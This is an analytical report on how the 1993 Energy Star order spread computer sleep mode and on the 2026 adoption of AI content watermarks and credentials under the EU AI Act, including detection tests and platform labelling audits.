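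Sleep mode was probably cheap to add. The technology already existed in laptops, and manufacturers told Johnson and Zoi that some efficiency improvements could even lower their costs. The order was also meant to change the common product line, since one of its stated purposes was to speed up efficient designs "in standard computer equipment". Little direct evidence shows how individual companies made the decision, but the sales figures fit the explanation. Half of the 14.8 million computers shipped in 1994 qualified for the label. Even if the federal government bought 5% of all computers that year and every one of them qualified, 90% of the qualifying machines went to other buyers.

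### How much of the growth came from the order

The Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012) gives the share of US shipments that qualified each year.

| Year | Computers | Monitors | Printers | Fax machines | Copiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 41% | 19% | 80% | | |
| 1994 | 50% | 50% | 98% | | |
| 1995 | 73% | 93% | 98% | 14% | 24% |
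| 1996 | 79% | 95% | 100% | 57% | 35% |
| 1997 | 86% | 95% | 100% | 74% | 45% |
| 1998 | 92% | 95% | 100% | 91% | 65% |
| 1999 | 47% | 48% | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| 2000 | 86% | 95% | 100% | 99% | 94% |

We have no figure for the share of computers that qualified before the order, but it must have been close to zero. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Energy star computers* reports that the first compliant products reached the market in June 1993. The 41% figure for 1993 therefore looks odd, because about 70% of the computers sold from June to December would have had to qualify. EPA (1994) reported that just over 40% of computers sold between July 1993 and June 1994 met the requirements, so the 1993 figure may describe those twelve months instead.

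The collapse in 1999 is also an artefact, not a decline in the machines' energy efficiency. EPA revised the requirements for computers and monitors that year, as *Specification Dates for ENERGY STAR-Labeled Consumer Electronics and Office Equipment* shows, and many models had to qualify again. The share for computers fell similarly after the 2007 revision, from 81% in 2006 to 21% in 2008.

ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012) credits the order with a significant increase in supply. By the end of 1994, buyers could choose from more than 2,000 qualifying models, including printers, and every major manufacturer was taking part. *Energy-Efficient Purchasing by State and Local Government*, by Harris, Brown and colleagues, likewise lists the first Energy Star computers among the successes of governments buying new technology early. Neither account tests what would have happened without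 the order, and the retrospective is the programme's assessment of itself.

Growth had begun before the order. Companies with a third of the market had signed up ten months before it, and *Asleep on the job*, an article apparently written before the logo's debut in June 1993, reports 18 participating firms. Products that went on sale two months after the order were almost certainly in development before it. Johnson and Zoi wrote in 1992 that it was only a matter of time before most computers had a sleep mode.

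They also cite an official estimate that assumed the programme would reach 65% of the market by 2000. Computers passed that level in 1995, but the five-year gap doesn't show how much the order sped up adoption. The programme's 1992 plans already included federal purchasing, so the estimate was not a forecast of growth without it. Those plans could also have led manufacturers to expect a federal requirement. If so, some of the government's influence came before the order, and a comparison of sales before and after April 1993 would miss it.

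The record for fax machines suggests that the label could spread quickly without the 1993 order. The order did not name them, yet the share that qualified rose from 14% to 91% in three years, faster than the share of computers did. Copiers, which the order also left out, took longer. This comparison is rough, because agencies were under broader instructions to buy efficient products and many of the same companies made several kinds of equipment.

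Harris and Johnson faced the same difficulty with later federal purchasing rules, and concluded that there was no credible way to separate the rules' effect from the label's. The two reinforced each other, since agencies used the label to decide what to buy, and their purchases gave manufacturers a reason to earn it. The order probably sped up adoption by removing the doubt about demand that had held manufacturers back, but nobody can say by how many months or percentage points. The case does support the claim that buying power, combined with a ready-made standard and an inexpensive feature, can get suppliers to change quickly. The share of new computers that qualified rose from almost none to nearly three-quarters in about two years.

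### Counting the machines that were asleep

Shipment figures show how many computers were able to sleep. To find out how many did, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which advised EPA on the programme, went into offices after most people had gone home. Their main measure was the share of machines asleep among those that people had not switched off:

working rate = asleep / (asleep + fully on)

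*Field Surveys of Office Equipment Operating Patterns* (Webber, Roberson and colleagues, 2001) describes a survey in 2000 of eleven sites, nine around San Francisco and two in Washington. The researchers found most of the sites through personal contacts, and recorded 1,280 desktop computers and 1,458 monitors. The rate of working power management was 56% for monitors but only about 5% for computers. The figure for computers was a minimum, because the researchers relied on indicator lights and many computers had no light to show that they were asleep.

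The next survey, in 2003, dealt with that problem. When a computer's state was unclear, Roberson, Webber and colleagues (2004, *After-hours Power Status of Office Equipment and Energy Use of Miscellaneous Plug-Load*) clamped a meter around its power cord and touched the mouse. If the current jumped, the computer had been asleep. The survey covered 1,453 desktop computers and 1,598 monitors in sixteen buildings in California, Georgia and Pennsylvania, including offices, schools and clinics. The working rate for desktop computers was 6%, and almost all the sleeping ones were in a single healthcare building.

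| Equipment | Qualifying share of shipments, 2003 | Working rate, 2003 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 83% | 6% |
| Monitors | 95% | 72% |

If the shipment shares are roughly right for the machines in these buildings, the implied pass-through was about 7% for computers and 76% for monitors. Old equipment can't explain much of the gap for computers, because offices replaced computers every four to six years and the qualifying share had been above 80% in most years since 1997. The surveyed buildings were not a representative sample, each visit recorded only one moment, and the survey could not determine the settings of a computer that somebody had switched off.

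*PC and Monitor Night Status*, by Nordman, Meier and Piette, gives higher rates. It reviewed 17 earlier studies and estimated that power saving was enabled and working on 35% of Energy Star computers and 65% of Energy Star monitors. Results for computers in those studies ranged from none of more than 1,150 machines to nine out of ten in a tiny sample. Most of the studies took place in public institutions, and the estimates give more weight to the more recent audits and assume a slight improvement. The 2003 survey is probably the better guide to its own period because of its meter readings, but even 35% is far below the share of computers that qualified for the label.

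One of the reviewed studies checked both whether power saving was enabled and whether it worked. Of the computers studied, about half had it enabled, but it worked on only 10%, or 25% of the Energy Star models. An audit of settings alone would therefore also have overstated how often power saving worked.

These gaps caused errors in forecasts. Nordman and colleagues mention a 1995 projection of energy savings that assumed power saving would be enabled on every machine. In its own forecasts for EPA, the Berkeley laboratory had assumed 80% for monitors, until the 2000 survey found 56%. It had assumed 90% for printers, but the survey found 96% among those whose settings the team could determine.

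### Why monitors slept and computers didn't

Part of the answer is that an Energy Star monitor powered down by itself when the computer stopped sending a picture. If the computer stayed on, the monitor needed a signal that depended on the computer's operating system settings. Roberson and colleagues matched each monitor to its desktop computer and found a large difference.

| State of the desktop computer | Share of monitors asleep, among those not switched off |
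|---|---|
| Off, or sending no signal | 98% |
| Asleep | 96% |
| On | 53% |

Power saving in computers always depended on software. Windows NT, common in offices around 2000, did not support power saving for the computer or the monitor without extra software. Network traffic could also keep a computer awake even when its settings were correct.

Employers also often had reasons to keep computers awake. A sleeping computer might miss an overnight backup or software installation, or be unavailable to someone working from home, while a sleeping monitor causes none of these problems. At a health insurer in the 2000 survey, managers told staff to leave their computers on so that technicians could install software at night. Three-quarters of the computers there were fully on and 1% were asleep.

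*Energy Star PCs Debut* (Microprocessor Report, July 1993) predicted that most of the savings would come from monitors, because network traffic and incoming faxes would not affect them. Companies that made network software were waiting to see whether Energy Star was a fad before adapting their products. A forecaster could therefore have predicted different pass-through for monitors and computers, even though both carried the same label, by asking what would stop working when each one slept.

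The 1993 order could not solve this problem through purchasing, because the settings could change after delivery. In January 2007, President Bush extended federal policy to machines in use by ordering agencies to enable the Energy Star features on their computers and monitors, as Route Fifty's *Bush directs feds to be energy-efficient* (2007) reported. This made the agencies, which controlled the settings, responsible for enabling the features, fourteen years after the government had first required sellers to ship computers with sleep mode switched on.

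## Watermarks and content credentials: adoption by AI companies and device makers

AI companies have more control over the marks on AI-made media than computer makers had over sleep settings, which office workers could override. AI companies usually run their models on their own servers, so they can mark a file before the customer receives it. A few companies can therefore mark a very large number of files. It is hard to tell why they decided to do so, because many of those decisions came close to a European legal deadline in August 2026.

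### How the marks work

Content credentials rely on a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. The software that makes the file calculates the hash, adds it to the record and signs the whole record with a secret key. A checking tool recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted issuers. When OpenAI's checking service finds credentials on an image, it can return the issuer, the model and the time the model made the image, to the second.

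This record sits in a separate part of the file from the picture, so software can drop it without changing how the picture looks. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content and Implications under the EU* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that social platforms often do this automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Adobe reduces the problem with a fingerprint, a code calculated from the picture, which can help a service find the lost record in a database.

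SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels, so it can remain after the content credentials are gone. But it carries much less information than the credentials do, and a detector can't use it to list later edits.

If losses are independent, and r₁ and r₂ are the pass-through rates of the two marks, the chance that at least one reaches the viewer is:

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

If 40% of credentials and 80% of watermarks survived independently, 88% of files carrying both would arrive with at least one intact. The real share is probably lower because heavy editing can damage both. An edit can also leave the two contradicting each other, and there is no standard yet for which one a reader should believe.

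A text watermark works by influencing which words the model chooses. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes Google's version, SynthID-Text, as a tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities. A secret key and the preceding words determine a random-looking value for each candidate, and the candidate with the higher value wins each round.

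A simplified version with one round and two candidates shows why some text is hard to mark. Suppose the key gives every possible word a value of 0 or 1, as if by a coin toss. If the model draws the same word twice, the key has nothing to choose between. Let D be the chance that the two draws differ, and p(x) the model's probability for word x. Then:

D = 1 − Σ p(x)²

Words in unmarked text have an average value of 1/2. When the two draws differ, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four, so the average in marked text is 1/2 + D/4. A detector with the key averages the values over a passage of T words. Marked text will typically score above unmarked text by about:

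D × √T / 2 standard deviations

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might be equally likely to choose "overcast" or "grey", so D is 0.5. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so D is close to zero. If D averages 0.5, a passage of 100 words scores 2.5 standard deviations above unmarked text. If D averages 0.1, the same separation takes 2,500 words. Real systems use more rounds and get a stronger signal, but they still need long passages with plenty of choice between words.

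### Fifty image systems in early 2025

The best baseline for images is a study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, done before any European obligation applied. They chose 50 popular image generators, mostly from top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, plus some on Hugging Face, a site where developers share and run AI models. They made at least two pictures with each system, using a harmless prompt ("A PhD student") and one that asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the files with every detection tool they could find, and read each company's documentation and any public code.

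The researchers reported that 19 systems, or 38%, used some kind of machine-readable mark. Their system-by-system results show that five of the 19 marked only some of their images.

| Type of system | Systems | Mark found or documented | Mark on some images only | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Another company's model, used through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
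| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Model not disclosed | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 31 |

Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images consistently, compared with six of the other 40 systems. Larger companies had their own reasons to mark images, because many of them also run social platforms or search engines that AI-made pictures can clutter, and because training a model on other models' output can make it worse. Makers of small apps have less to gain, and some of their customers want pictures that nobody can identify as AI-made.

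Apps built on a model that came with a watermark often produced images without it. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models anyone can download, include an open-source watermark with some of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found this watermark in six systems whose providers had not disclosed it, but many other systems using these companies' models had no detectable mark. None of the five Hugging Face model pages they tested produced marked images.

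Most of the marks were also fragile. Twelve systems used metadata, but only five of those used C2PA, and the other seven had nothing equivalent to its signature. Eight systems used a watermark, and only Google's Gemini used both metadata and a watermark. Only nine systems had visible labels, and users could remove the label in five of them, sometimes by paying for a subscription.

The 38% figure is a share of systems, so ChatGPT counts the same as a little-known phone app. The share of images with a mark was probably higher, since the big companies marked theirs and presumably made far more of them. The survey could also have missed secret watermarks, and where a system had no download button, saving the image another way may have removed its metadata.

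### The adoption record since then

The main steps cluster around 2 August 2026, when the marking rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply.

| Date | Step | Relation to the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic found C2PA | Before the Act |
| 2024 | OpenAI adds credentials to DALL·E 3 images, and Google adds a watermark to Gemini's text | Two years before the rules applied |
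| 19 May 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API | Eleven weeks before |
| 24 July 2026 | Google names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners | Same post in which Google says it is signing the EU code |
| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to audio | Two days before |
| 10 August 2026 | Anthropic sets out worldwide marking for new Claude models | Eight days after, to comply with the Act |
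| 5 October 2026 | OpenAI announces a text watermark in the EU | To comply with the Act |
| Early December 2026 | Anthropic's marks cover older Claude models too | Grace period for older systems ends on 2 December |

The OpenAI dates for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) and its later updates. News coverage can misdate adoption. OpenAI had been attaching C2PA credentials since 2024, and in May 2026 its products met C2PA's formal conformance requirements, which lets other platforms trust and preserve the records. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID to make AI-generated images easier* reported that month that OpenAI was adopting C2PA, so a forecaster who took the headline as the adoption date would be two years late.

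The same announcement included a larger change, which The Next Web described as the first use of SynthID in a major rival's products. Google had become an upstream supplier of the watermark, so other AI companies no longer had to invent their own. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, named the other partners without saying which of their products carry the mark or since when. The list supports the claim that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and the Korean internet company Kakao were working with SynthID by July, but it doesn't show how much of their output has a watermark.

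Camera and phone makers use content credentials to show that a picture came from a camera rather than an AI model. Leica added them to a camera in 2023, and Google added them to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. OpenAI says that news organisations are adopting the same standard. Apple's partnership with Google concerns a watermark for AI-made content, so it is little evidence of whether ordinary iPhone photographs will carry a signed record.

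### What European law required

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies that offer AI systems under their own names (providers) must mark the output in a machine-detectable form. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and much is open to dispute under that wording. Those who use the systems professionally (deployers) have a separate duty to tell people when a picture, video or recording is a deepfake, and to label some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

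The marking duty applies to finished systems such as apps, not to companies that only supply the underlying model. Rijsbosch and colleagues criticise this because it burdens many small app makers, while a few model developers could add stronger marks earlier in the chain. Their survey supports the criticism, since small apps were the least likely to mark anything.

Systems already on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, companies don't have to mark AI-generated content that was made public before August.

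The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a recognised way to comply with Article 50. Six independent experts drafted it in consultation with more than 187 participants, and it lists its publication date as 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50, may have to compare its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information from regulators.

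About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, but most had not promised to mark anything. Organisations can sign the provider section, which covers marking, the deployer section, or both. A later European Commission list has 95 signatories for the provider section and 192 for the deployer section. The 95 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as organisations outside the AI industry, such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council.

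Some important companies were also missing from the list in September. Of the ten companies in the 2025 survey that ran their own image models, only OpenAI and Google were on it. Adobe, Midjourney and xAI were not, although all three already marked their images in some way when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them. Apple and ElevenLabs were also missing, despite being SynthID partners.

### Which steps were voluntary

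The steps taken before 2026 look the most voluntary. OpenAI and Google were marking content about two years before they had to, and eight of the ten companies with their own image models had some form of mark by early 2025. Some of these companies may have been preparing for the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, but two years is a long time to comply ahead of a deadline, and the companies' own interests explain the choice reasonably well. Signing photographs in cameras is voluntary in a stricter sense, because Article 50's marking duty applies only to AI output.

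OpenAI's steps in May and July 2026 are harder to classify. Its May announcement presented the image watermark as part of its existing work on provenance and did not mention the law. However, the company knew the deadline, and OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) endorsed the EU code the day after the code was published. OpenAI applies the image marks worldwide, which suggests it sees some value in them beyond compliance. The law may mainly have affected the timing.

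The law's influence is much clearer for text. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues list its reasons, which included the number of false accusations that even a small error rate would cause at scale and the burden on people who use AI to write in a second language. Those problems remained in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI released a text watermark anyway, by default only in the EU. The main change since 2024 was the legal duty.

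Google is a partial counterexample, because it has voluntarily watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. But a forecast based on Google alone would have been wrong about OpenAI for two years.

Anthropic also attributes its text watermark to the Act, yet applies it everywhere. It says it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region" and is still evaluating other approaches. Computer makers faced a similar choice in 1993, when one product line could be cheaper than a separate version for the government. Coverage outside Europe could therefore fall if Anthropic finds a reliable way to limit the watermark by region.

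### Claude's watermark and the backlash

Anthropic's watermark is on by default, and users cannot turn it off. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Anthropic applies it at the model level, so it also reaches customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. By early December 2026, the page listed 19 supported models, going back to Claude Opus 3, though six of the older ones may not mark text reliably under some developer settings. Content credentials have narrower coverage because Claude attaches them only when it creates a supported type of file on a platform that offers that function.

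Nemecek and colleagues describe the uproar that followed the announcement, including online discussions with thousands of participants and press reports of cancelled subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Published research has found that such watermarks generally survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. This contradicts both the complaint that the watermark was useless because anyone could remove it and the complaint that nobody could escape it.

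404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All About* objected that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. A careful writer would have a reason to prefer "overcast" to "grey". Anthropic answers that a random number already decided such choices, and the watermark only changes where that number comes from. If so, the objection applies equally to Claude's unmarked text.

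There was also a dispute about people who use Claude only to edit their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by a press officer could end up with an AI signature. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that the Act exempts proofreading and that a fully AI-written article can sometimes appear without a label. Anthropic replied that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas may leave too little to detect. A translation leaves more to detect because Claude chooses every word. It is still unknown how often a detector would flag lightly edited human text.

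In two years, Google's text watermark had attracted far less attention than Anthropic's, as Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) noted. This is probably partly because Anthropic announced its watermark as a legal requirement with no opt-out. The backlash could have made a company retreat from an optional feature, but Anthropic extended the watermark to its older models over the following months, as the law required.

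### Tests on prose and code

Outsiders can't compare Claude's marked and unmarked text, because Anthropic does not release matching samples. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested Google's public version of SynthID-Text on two small models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used the setting meant to preserve the quality of each answer.

For prose, each model answered each of 500 open-ended prompts three times: once with a watermark, once without a watermark but from the same random starting point, and once without a watermark from a different starting point. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much ordinary answers differ by chance. The limits for what would count as equal quality were set before the test.

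The watermarked prose passed the quality test on both models. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, changed by only 0.3%. In blind comparisons, an AI judge chose the watermarked answer 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, with most comparisons ending in a tie. The watermark made no more difference than changing the random starting point. Google also found no difference in user feedback across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, but it ran that test itself and published only the totals.

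For code, they made ten attempts at each of 364 programming problems and checked whether the programs passed their tests. They also measured how well a detector found the watermark when its threshold was set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake.

| Result | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Working code with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Working code without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
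| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation score for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation score for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Tokens are words or pieces of words. The separation score is the chance that the detector ranks a random marked sample above a random unmarked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Watermarking made Llama's code about three percentage points worse and did not measurably worsen Gemma's. Users who feared it would harm their code were therefore mostly wrong about this version of the method, though three points could matter to somebody who relies on Llama. The bigger problem is that the watermark hardly worked on code. Between 25 and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without it because the model had so few acceptable choices, and most of the programs were also short. Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of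 its watermark, but the Act still requires that output be detectable.

These results don't establish how well Claude's or ChatGPT's watermarks work, because the models were small, the prompts were in English, and the detector simply averaged the key's values. Google also supplies a trained detector that may do better. Still, the detection rates for prose are in the same range as those OpenAI reported for Spanish and Romanian at the same false-alarm rate. Forecasters would be far too optimistic to assume that every watermarked answer is detectable, even if nobody edits the text.

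### Privacy

Many users suspected that the text watermark identified them. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor its key contains anything that could reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. The published SynthID-Text method supports this claim because it doesn't carry a message.

Nemecek and colleagues explain that this isn't proof, because a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by checking which key matched, without adding anything to the text. From outside, that system would look the same as one with a single shared key. Only an auditor with access to the keys could tell them apart, and no accredited body does such audits yet. Neither the suspicion nor the denial can therefore be confirmed, although there is no evidence that Anthropic assigns keys this way.

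Content credentials raise a more practical concern because they are designed to carry information. A record naming the person who filmed police violence, for example, could endanger them. WITNESS, a human-rights group that helps people document abuses on video, has long argued that provenance systems should show how a file was made without revealing who made it. Anthropic says its credentials record only that Claude made or processed the file, and OpenAI says its checker does not identify a file's creator. Users can check part of this themselves because any C2PA tool can read the record, but they can't do the same with a text watermark.

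### Who can check

By December 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered free public checkers for files, but neither let the general public check text. OpenAI's checker covers images and audio, and Anthropic's finds credentials that Claude has attached to files. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and for some businesses that need it for their own compliance.

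Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early version of this kind of watermark in 2022 and used to work at OpenAI, was pleased that the law had passed but disappointed by the lack of effective public detectors, according to Byrne's (2026) *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main failure is that outsiders can't verify either the users' complaints or the companies' assurances, which encourages people to assume the worst.

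Checking text could become harder as more providers adopt watermarks. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open-weight model, each with its own key. A reader who finds a suspicious post would have to consult a hundred detectors. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing and the errors are independent, a given human text has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of being flagged by at least one. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms, but the detectors would miss more watermarked text.

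Companies that share a watermarking technology don't necessarily share a detector. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID for images, but its checker looks only for marks from OpenAI's tools. The EU code commits its signatories to providing detection but does not specify a common interface. Nemecek and colleagues propose an interface that would let a reader submit a text once and get a scored answer from every provider, with stated error rates. The companies could keep their keys secret. If the EU code proves inadequate, Article 50 allows the Commission to impose common rules.

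Researchers can already measure much of what the law has changed for images. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tool and archived the pictures they made, so anyone can repeat the 2025 survey on the same systems. A repeat would be most informative for the 40 systems that did not run on their provider's own model, since most companies that used their own models were already marking images before the law applied.

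## Content credentials on platforms: how much reaches the viewer

People see a lot of AI-made media on social platforms. A mark that an AI company adds to a file helps viewers there only if the platform detects it and displays a label. In audits from 2026, the share of AI-made test files that platforms labeled ranged from about one in seven to more than four in five, depending on the platform, the date and the AI tools used.

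### From export to display

An image file exported from ChatGPT has both content credentials and an invisible watermark. If the user posts a screenshot instead of the file, the platform never receives the credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that re-encoding and most upload paths also remove them, so missing credentials do not prove anything about a picture's origin.

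If the user uploads the original file, the platform has to look for the right signal. The file can record that AI made the picture in its C2PA credentials or in Digital Source Type, an ordinary photo metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. A platform that checks only one will miss files that use only the other.

The platform may then compress the picture or make smaller copies. This can delete the credentials, or leave them attached to a picture that no longer matches the hash they contain. A platform that reads the credentials first can save the result in its own database and still show viewers a label.

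Some platforms read credentials without telling viewers. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that platforms sometimes use C2PA data only for internal purposes (*Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering*, 2025). Labels can also be hard to find. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

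Finally, another user may download the picture and post it elsewhere. If the first platform removed the credentials, the second can rely only on the watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a watermark can reconnect a file to a fuller record stored online, but this helps only if the second platform looks for that watermark.

### Indicator's two audits

For a 2025 article, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta spent three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool.

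Mantzarlis ran a second audit for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator found that a file's chance of being labeled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used to upload it. IPTC compared the results with the files' metadata, which explains many of the failures.

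| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Files it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three companies. This probably explains why both scored 67%, the score they would get if every company supplied a third of the files. A platform's score therefore depends heavily on which tools the auditor picks. If Mantzarlis had used only OpenAI's tools, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100%. With only Meta's tools, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube would have scored zero.

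The totals of the two audits aren't strictly comparable, because the first included TikTok's own tool and the second didn't. The units also differ, since 516 is a number of posts and 200 is a number of files, and one file can go to several platforms. Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October, but the change of tools could account for some of the increase. One improvement clearly came from the generators' side, where Google had started to attach C2PA metadata more consistently.

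Some of the remaining failures also began with the generator. Meta AI used only the IPTC field and apparently added no content credentials, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA but followed different versions of the specification, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler one. Blame for such mismatches is hard to assign, since Meta could have added credentials and LinkedIn could have read the IPTC field. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both the IPTC field and content credentials, which would be more practical than waiting for every platform to read every format.

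### A wider test in September 2026

The most informative later audit is *Drowning in AI Slop*, by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026). On 21 September, they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled | Share |
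|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| YouTube (videos only) | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| X | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Total | 59 | 36 | 61% |

Only Luma's two files had no machine-readable signal. Excluding them, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%), barely higher than the rate with them included. The other 18 uploads contained a signal but received no label. TikTok says it detects C2PA metadata, yet it missed both of OpenAI's files, which had valid C2PA credentials. The four platforms labelled only one of seven uploads from Kling, a Chinese tool that puts an AI label in its metadata but no C2PA credentials.

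Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files (82%) in September, up from 14% in March. It apparently wasn't reading C2PA data in March, but in September it labelled every file from OpenAI, Google and Grok. The 82% is imprecise because each file is worth about six percentage points, but sampling error can't plausibly explain the rise. Six of the 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which would leave 8 of the 17 files with a label in plain view.

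YouTube may have become worse at recognising OpenAI's files. It recognised all of them in March but missed the only one tested in September, a video made through OpenAI's developer tools. The cause could be a fault at YouTube or a difference in how the developer tools mark videos.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still detect their own companies' watermarks, which is good evidence that a watermark can survive on a platform that deletes the credentials. TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the files it served, in both the metadata and new content credentials. The other platforms largely did not, so the next platform to receive one of their files would have fewer signals to detect.

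### Labels in ordinary feeds

An upload test uses fresh files with intact signals, so its results are close to a best case. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts at the end of August to see what users encounter. They searched for risky topics, such as "war" and "trump", and for AI terms. They examined a random 500 of the posts by eye and applied the European Commission's definition of a deepfake.

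Among the posts from the risky searches, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Labels were more common on posts from the AI searches, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also willing to declare that they used AI.

The gap between 33% in the feed and 61% in the upload test has several likely causes. Some creators use tools that add no mark, some remove the marks, and some repost files that another platform has stripped. The 33% is also uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs. They probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they could not identify as AI-made had an AI label from the platform.

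AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that audits algorithms, found in 2025 that about half of the AI images in TikTok's search results had a label. On Instagram the share was 23%, based on only 13 posts.

Disclosure in advertising looks much worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection and so has an interest in finding undisclosed AI. Its software flagged about one in 11 of the ad files that 509 brands ran on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody knows how many of the flags were wrong, but even if half were, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%.

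Viewers who see no label can't easily check for themselves. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

Platforms have kept changing their systems since these tests. In November, X was testing a new automated way to tag posts that may be AI-made (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). In December, Instagram moved partly in the other direction by putting more of the responsibility for labeling on creators (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Creators already supplied about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, but people who want to deceive are the least likely to declare that they used AI.

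### Credentials on news sites

IPTC also runs a crawler called Metawatch, which collects images from news sites around the world and checks each one for a C2PA manifest, the signed record that holds the credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one by 1 July 2026.

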